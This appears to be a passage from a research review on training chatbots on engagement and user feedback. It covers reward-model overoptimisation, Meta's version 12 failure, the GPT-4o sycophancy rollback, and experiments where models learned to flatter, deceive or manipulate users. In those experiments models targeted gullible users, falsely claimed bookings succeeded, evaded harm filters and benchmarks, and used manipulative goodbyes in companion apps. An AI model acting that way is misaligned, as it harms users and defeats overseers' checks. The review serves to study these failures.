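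In this simple model, selection either helps or harms from the start, and more of it only increases the effect. But developers often see a gain that later turns into a loss. This can happen when the reward model badly overrates a few rare outputs.

Suppose value and appeal are independent for 99% of replies. The other 1% contain a trick that gives them a predicted engagement of 10, far above almost any ordinary reply, and a value of −1. The results depend on how many replies the developer chooses from:

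| Replies to choose from | Average predicted engagement | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 9.7 | −0.83 |

Predicted engagement rises with each row of the table, while value peaks and then collapses. The chance that at least one reply contains the trick is only 15% with 16 replies, but 92% with 256. A developer who had tested only up to 16 would therefore have good reason to keep increasing the number. Reinforcement learning can be even riskier, because it can train the model to use the trick often instead of only selecting it when it appears by chance.

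### Wrong about behaviour, or right about behaviour and wrong for the user

The generator can exploit errors in the reward model's predictions, producing outputs that score highly but don't make users click, reply or return any more than before. This is a prediction failure. In an endorsement failure, users do reply more and come back more often, but wouldn't approve on reflection of what they got.

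An A/B test on engagement can detect a prediction failure, because engagement doesn't rise as expected. In an endorsement failure engagement does rise, so the test doesn't reveal the problem and the developer will probably read the result as success.

A more accurate reward model is the usual remedy for a prediction failure, but it can make an endorsement failure worse. In the business plan example, suppose that $V + E$ is now the engagement users would really show. If the reward model's own errors are as large as the real variation in engagement, choosing the reply it scores highest out of 16 leaves the user about 0.15 worse off, compared with 0.22 if it predicts engagement perfectly.

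### Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel

The main failure with Meta's twelfth model for its AI characters, released in November 2024, was that the reward model wrongly predicted an improvement. Before each release, the team had the old and new models answer the same prompts and counted how often the reward model scored the new one's answer higher. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on conversations from the public product. In the A/B test, engagement depth then fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%), and engagement breadth barely changed.

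An earlier warning was the win rate of only 43.7% on internal conversations, which came from Meta's own testers and contractors. The reward model generally scored the old version higher there. *CharacterFlywheel* concludes that the model had overfitted to the public conversations used to train the reward model, and had moved towards replies for which the scores were unreliable. Since those scores came mainly from annotators' rankings, the link between annotators' judgements and users' engagement had broken down.

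Meta then set a limit. The win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Here are the versions on either side of the failure:

| Version | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in engagement depth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
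| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

The table supports the limit rather weakly. Versions 11 and 14 both had win rates above 65%, and both raised depth by more than 10%. The paper states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only under a different reward model, which evaluates both replies together and gave it a win rate of 64.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70%.

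The gap between the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and about five or less for the others. It also has a sounder rationale, since a real improvement should carry over to conversations less like those the reward model was trained on. But one failure is not enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous.

Neither check measures endorsement, so a version that users found hard to stop using could have a modest win rate on both kinds of conversation and do very well in the A/B test.

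### Four biases in models of user signals

Meta's team also considered using predictions of users' behaviour directly in reinforcement learning. The predictions looked trustworthy at first. In a small study, the predicted probabilities of continuing and of a thumbs-up agreed closely with the main reward model, and their scores tended to rise from version 7 to version 12. In hindsight, that rise should have been worrying, because it suggests that the predictions missed version 12's failure too. The team then looked more closely and found four biases that a generator could exploit.

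One failure comes from delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, and it asks which month she has in mind. She answers without rating the question, then gives the itinerary a thumbs-up. The question made the itinerary better, but only the itinerary has a thumbs-up in the log. A classifier trained on many such conversations learns that long, concrete answers get thumbs-ups and clarifying questions don't. A generator trained on the classifier's scores would guess the month instead of asking.

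People also tend to leave a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The classifier can't distinguish a rating of the pleasantry from a rating of the half-hour of help before it, so it attributes the thumbs-up to the pleasantry. Han and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Meta AI on love reactions and it started saying goodbye too often. *CharacterFlywheel* links this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, since flattery is common at the end of a conversation.

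The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of ratings on images are positive but only 60% of those on role-play. A classifier can then reach a respectable accuracy by recognising the type of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. A generator trained on the classifier's scores might learn to send a picture in the middle of a role-play, because that makes the conversation look like one that gets good ratings.

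The remaining bias is carry-over from earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed a conversation for twenty minutes is likely to rate the next reply well even if it is mediocre, and a user who is already annoyed may not reward a good one. The classifier therefore learns to infer the user's mood from the conversation so far. This helps it predict ratings but not choose between candidate replies to the same message, because those replies all share the same history. The differences between their scores may be mostly noise, and reinforcement learning would still train the model on them.

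Earlier turns in a conversation can skew a model's style even when the reward is not biased. Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes the rise to the generator copying the style of earlier messages, and now also cleans the prompts.

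Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used the signals only as extra scores when ranking replies for rejection sampling. It is unclear from the paper whether version 12 was trained on these signals. Rejection sampling has the same biases, but it limits how much they can change the generator. Choosing the best of 16 replies can make any particular reply at most 16 times as likely, while reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ can make it thousands of times as likely. This limit weakens if the developer repeatedly retrains on the chosen replies, because each round starts from the model produced by the last.

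### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users' behaviour in the tests had looked good, and the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI later said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This conflicted with the company's published rules for its models, which, as Fortune pointed out, state that the assistant exists to help users and not to flatter them.

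The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

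An invented example shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose a frank reply scores one point higher on the primary reward and a flattering reply scores two points higher on the thumbs reward. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank reply leads by 0.1, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one leads by 0.2. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the replies were equally likely to begin with, the model goes from writing the frank reply 2.7 times as often as the flattering one to writing the flattering one 7.4 times as often as the frank one. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, so nobody outside the company knows how large its change was.

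OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

The A/B test was not an independent check, because the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up and the test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These all measure whether the model pleases people in the moment, so a model trained to do that should score well. Only the testers asked whether the assistant should behave this way.

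By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

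Two things may explain why the test group liked a model that drew so many complaints within days. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical, and people in a small test can't compare the answers they get. Someone whose business idea is called brilliant may be pleased until he sees that everyone else's idea gets the same praise.

### What reporters learned about the engagement metrics

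OpenAI's account mainly blames ratings, but later reporting gives a larger role to return visits. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the April update and narrowed them down to a handful based on intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

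Choosing HH from the finalists was a small best-of-$n$ selection among whole models rather than replies, and user behaviour was part of the score. A developer can therefore optimise for engagement without putting it in a reward. OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

The two accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the mistake is harder to excuse if the Times account is right.

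The rollback also didn't remove the problem. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, GG, which had gains in maths, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG came before the April changes, so the new thumbs reward can't fully explain the sycophancy.

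A Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, points to an earlier cause. The article reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. The approach also produced a large rise in daily users. OpenAI kept relying on it even though some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

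OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices and thumbs ratings, which are quick judgements, and used engagement metrics to help decide which version to release. As far as anyone has reported, it didn't train the model on clicks or session length, so this isn't a clean case of training on engagement. It still fits an endorsement failure fairly well, because OpenAI withdrew the update even though it did better on both ratings and return visits.

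The amount of harm that followed is much less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases occurred over several months, not just the few days when HH was live, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but without a comparison group, we can't tell from that figure whether ChatGPT caused any of them.

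A month-long study by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants is more directly relevant to using return visits as a training target. On average, participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. But a company that counted heavy use as success would be counting many people who were doing badly as successes.

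### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to include tests for sycophancy in its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The Journal reports that OpenAI adjusted its training so that user feedback would not influence later models too much. Letting concerns about behaviour block a release probably matters most, since it lets testers override the metrics.

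GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less agreeable. Psychiatrists at Stanford worked with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user wrote that the bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of success.

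That user may be right about his own case. People who had used GPT-4o for months, tried its replacement and asked for the old one back were making a more informed choice than someone pressing thumbs-up, although people who had come to depend on a flattering companion would also ask for it back.

Commercial pressure has since pushed OpenAI back toward engagement. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should lead the LM Arena ranking. The Journal reports that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now get the benefits. He could be right if the new tests for sycophancy are good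 enough, but sycophancy is only the endorsement failure that OpenAI already knows about, and a test for it wouldn't necessarily catch a model that keeps people talking by some other means.

By August 2026 OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4o, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced replacements for GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. GPT-4o's problems are therefore evidence about a way of training and choosing models, not about how ChatGPT behaves now.

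In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight states sued the company in October (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections, including parental controls and break reminders. The published accounts don't establish whether return visits were ever part of the reward or only helped OpenAI choose between finished models, but the internal records could settle this.

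## How models learn to manipulate the people who rate them

A chatbot trained on users' reactions can earn more reward by giving people what they already want, or by changing what they believe, feel or want so that they react more favourably to its responses. Training rewards both, so a model can learn to manipulate people without having anything like an intention to do so. Researchers use the term "feedback gaming" for getting good feedback by influencing users instead of serving them.

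### Rewards that the AI can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's state of mind $\theta$ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ is the score she gives an action while in that state. The AI's action $a$ can change both the outside situation $s$ and $\theta$. A system that collects each score at the time of the action, as a recommender trained on clicks does, maximises the "real-time reward".

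$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

where $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps that training takes into account.

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and the AI can either show him one or do nothing. He gives the first one a score of −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who gives every later one +100. If doing nothing is worth zero, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns

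$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Converting Bob is a loss over one step, breaks even over two and is a gain from three onwards. With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's state of mind develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition covers good influence as well as bad. A tutor that got a student to enjoy a subject he hated could have the same numbers as Bob's case, so the mathematics alone can't identify manipulation. Someone has to decide which version of the person should judge the result, and the best policy for Bob depends on that decision:

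| Whose judgement counts | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Do nothing, but if he starts as a believer, keep him one |
| Bob's at each step | Convert him if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even with a horizon of one step |
| Every possible Bob must be at least as satisfied as with no AI | Do nothing |

A thumbs-up is closest to the third row, because the user gives it after the reply has had its effect. A single reply can therefore change her mind before she rates it, and be rewarded according to her new views. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing.

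### One reply or a whole conversation

Training on whole conversations can strengthen the incentive to manipulate. Some kinds of influence take several messages, so training on one reply at a time doesn't reinforce them. Others lower the score at first and raise it later. Suppose a companion chatbot hints that a user's friends don't appreciate her. She objects, which lowers the score for that reply by 3 points, but she also comes to rely on the chatbot more, which raises the score of every later reply by half a point. Training on single replies would discourage the hint, but training on the conversation's total score would encourage it if more than six replies usually followed.

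Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states of mind, where the AI can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the best average score per step is higher after the change than without it, changing her will maximise real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. This is because any loss from changing her happens once, while the gain grows with every step.

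A longer horizon can also work against manipulation. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, but one that looks further ahead may avoid it, because clickbait makes people trust later recommendations less. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. This only works if the harm eventually lowers the user's scores. A reader who feels cheated by clickbait stops clicking, but Bob is happy as a conspiracy theorist, so a longer horizon only increases the reward for converting him.

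Meta's reinforcement learning for its AI characters scored only the next reply, which limits the incentive to manipulate. Other developers are working on training over several turns. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulated users that rate an assistant after every turn, and used those ratings as the reward. This worked as well as having a separate model judge the replies and needed less than half the computing power, which makes this kind of training more practical.

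### The experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a simple training method would discover manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and let it talk to users played by language models in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
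|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Asks questions that reveal a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

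The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from 128,000 different situations. Another copy of Llama predicted how the user would rate each reply in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini did this in the advice setting.

The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. This suits thumbs-up data, which rarely comes in pairs. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers used the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones. They continued training until the ratings stopped rising.

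At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get good feedback from them. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every setting, but within a few rounds it began giving harmful replies, which then became more extreme. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging their drug use, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot's background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't call anyone gullible but other details distinguished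 the two groups.

Harmful replies can raise a model's average rating even if only a small minority of users are gameable. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. If 2% of users are gameable, giving harmful replies to everyone changes the average rating by $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$, while giving them only to gameable users changes it by $+0.02$. Targeting gameable users therefore maximises the average rating however few they are, provided the model can recognise them. A developer watching the average would hardly notice a gain of 0.02, and the other 98% of users would see no harmful replies to complain about.

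Carroll's theory suggests that longer conversations should make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Their results therefore come from short conversations and don't test the prediction.

### Safety training, filters and benchmarks

Two common safeguards did less than the researchers had expected. They first mixed standard safety data into every round of training, hoping to keep the model from giving the worst replies. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. A likely reason is that general examples of safe behaviour hardly conflict with a narrow habit of treating one kind of user differently, so the model can learn both.

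The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a detailed list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the kind of deception the chatbot learned. Without filtering, it learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, which the judge could easily catch. Once the filter removed those lies, training favoured whatever earned good ratings and got past the judge. The chatbot learned to talk users out of trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A traveller would soon discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged the trip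 because it couldn't book it.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge filtered out most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark on the trained models. The scores often hardly changed, and for the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users they didn't change at all. The benchmarks contain no cues that a user is gameable, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made some scores better than before training, even though the therapy model remained about as harmful. A developer relying on the benchmarks could therefore have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

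Checking replies to the training prompts worked better for the therapy and politics models, but the judge often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two settings. Usually only the developer can run this check, since outsiders don't have the prompts. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't reliable either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

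### How far the simulations can be trusted

Simulated users can show how a training method responds to a given kind of feedback, but not how common that feedback is, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn manipulation. The ratings in Anthropic's logs make that plausible, since conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions got more thumbs-up than average. However, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, those ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

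Dividing users into two fixed groups is also a simplification. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility varied with wording and context, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If so, the 2% would be different people at different times, which might make them harder for a model to recognise but would put many more people at risk. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) also relies on simulated users, and warns that they may lack the mood swings, irrationality and resistance of real people.

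*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), the closest replication, confirms the basic result but complicates it. The researchers trained 11 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. In one example, a trained Llama model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try", but gave sensible advice to a stressed new parent who asked about smoking.

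The researchers measured how much more harmful each model was towards gameable users than towards others. In the therapy setting, larger models were less harmful by this measure (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), because they found safe ways to earn high ratings, such as a warmer tone. In the advice and politics settings, larger models were more harmful (+0.81 and +0.72). The therapy prompts stated the user's character, while in the other settings the model had to infer it from how the user wrote, which larger models are probably better at. Further tests linked the opposite trends to this difference in the prompts and to the therapist role.

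When run before training, most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. The exception was sycophancy in the advice setting, where models that scored as less sycophantic were less harmful after training (a correlation of −0.87). This is compatible with the work of Williams and colleagues, who used sycophancy tests to look for damage after training, because a test may be better at identifying a vulnerable model than at detecting a targeted habit the model has already learned.

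The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which can only reinforce replies the model already produces fairly often. They say the earlier KTO method collects 160 conversations per round and trains on the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve one. If all three earn top ratings, they make up three of the ten positive examples. Selecting only the most popular conversations from a large log could therefore give a small minority a large influence. The replication doesn't test the 2% result, because half of its users are gameable.

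### Evidence from real people

None of these experiments trained a model on feedback from live users, which Williams and colleagues considered too costly and possibly unethical in the settings they studied. Some related experiments did involve real people, and their results support parts of the argument.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model with a reward based on people's choices between chatbot answers, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge its answers. Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. These people were evaluators, not users with something at stake. The model also had no information about them, so a model with information about its users would have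 more to exploit.

An experiment on political persuasion came closer to rewarding a model for changing people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. For two open models, this increased the average shift by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

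Researchers told chatbots to persuade almost 77,000 participants in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which the researchers had not intended. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the chatbots persuaded people by giving them more facts and figures, and so had more chances to get something wrong.

Personalising the chatbot with information about each person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points, much less than the work on targeting might suggest. This makes it less likely that tailoring political arguments would greatly increase models' influence over most people. But an average across thousands of people could hide a large effect on a few, and persuading someone to change an opinion is harder than encouraging a habit they already want to keep.

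Models can also exploit vulnerable people without any training on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's anxiety or money problems as an argument. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. These customers were simulated too, but the paper cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden goal raised real people's odds of choosing the worse option by a factor of five to eight. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so training on their ratings wouldn't have discouraged the manipulation.

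How well manipulation works depends on the subject. Figures in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) imply that, on financial questions, 49% of participants held a belief more strongly after talking to a model explicitly steered to manipulate, compared with 17% of those who used no AI. On health questions the shares were almost the same, at 59% and 58%.

### Moloch's Bargain

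A model can also learn to mislead an audience as a whole. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The paper uses "Moloch's Bargain" to mean competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety.

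The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 texts per task for problems before and after training. These are some of the results for text feedback, with the gain in percentage points above an even split against the untrained model:

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
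| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose by two or three percentage points, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post said 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

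The abstract makes the trade-off sound larger and neater than it was. It reports that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, which is correct for Qwen, but the rise was from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The 14.0% rise is about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance.

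The checks were crude too. The disinformation check only looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would flag a true statistic and miss a false claim without figures. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing short character sketches, some from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation still increased by almost a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

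In an online survey, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. Participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, but they didn't have to spend any money. The survey also doesn't show whether the pitches they preferred were the misleading ones. El and Zou point out that real users can know more than the source text contains and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

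Together, the results are reasonable evidence that rewarding an audience's choices can encourage exaggeration when the audience can't check the facts. They don't show that it always does, since Llama's disinformation on social media fell as its posts became more popular.

### When users say goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps provide some evidence from real products. De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets. They then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user in 200 conversations per app. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

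| App | Manipulative answers |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, teasing them with something they would miss, and describing the companion physically holding them back.

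In the researchers' experiment with live chats, every tactic they tested kept people talking longer than a polite goodbye did. A separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it:

| Answer to the goodbye | Average further messages | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 46 |
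| Teasing ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physically holding the user back | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 0.93 | 70 |

Demanding an answer, claiming to need the user and holding them back clearly increased people's intention to leave. Teasing kept people talking the longest and did not detectably increase that intention. A company that rewarded longer conversations and used retention as a check would probably drop the needy and coercive answers and keep the teasing one. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at recognising this tactic as manipulation. Recognising it does seem to help, because De Freitas and colleagues report that people who sensed a manipulative motive were less likely to keep talking out of curiosity. Participants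 rated their intention to leave after reading one imaginary exchange, so the ratings may not predict how many real users would quit after months of such messages.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, teasing was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

The study recorded what the companions wrote, not how the companies had trained them, so it doesn't show that training on engagement caused the apps' behaviour. A model initially trained on a lot of romantic fiction might plead with a departing user without any further training, or whoever wrote a possessive character might have instructed it to plead. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers, but it may also use a different model and different instructions.

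The differences between the apps don't show whether engagement training was responsible either. Chai, which published a reward for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five, although it may have changed its methods since 2023. Talkie had one of the highest rates, and its owner, MiniMax, also reports learning from users' behaviour. Meta's assistant said goodbye more often after training on love reactions. A company could test the effect of engagement training by saying goodbye to the same model before and after it, with the same characters and instructions, and comparing the answers.

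## How users and outsiders can game the signal

People can exploit an engagement signal too, because anyone who can click or vote can change the data a developer trains on. Some use thousands of fake accounts to make money, and others want to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood. Many more are ordinary users who skip a song they like so that the app will stop playing it while they work.

### Fake clicks and views

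A fake click raises an output's click-through rate (CTR) just as a real one does, unless a filter removes it. The effect on training depends on which outputs receive the fake clicks. Suppose text A has a CTR of 2.0% and text B has 2.4%, a lead of 20%. Bots that add one click per 100 impressions to both texts raise the rates to 3.0% and 3.4%, which cuts B's lead to 13%. Far fewer fake clicks can put A ahead if they all go to A. With 2,000 impressions each, the minimum in Meta's AdLlama data, A has 40 clicks and B has 48, so nine fake clicks on A reverse the preference label. JD.com's CAIG accepted training images with as few as 50 impressions, where one or two fake clicks could be enough.

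Systems that bid for advertising space also learn from clicks. Lunio's *State of Click Fraud Report 2026* warns that when bots imitate customers, these systems aim more ads at traffic that resembles the bots. Lunio has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against click fraud, but the mechanism is plausible. The output of a generative model trained on the same clicks could also drift towards whatever bots click.

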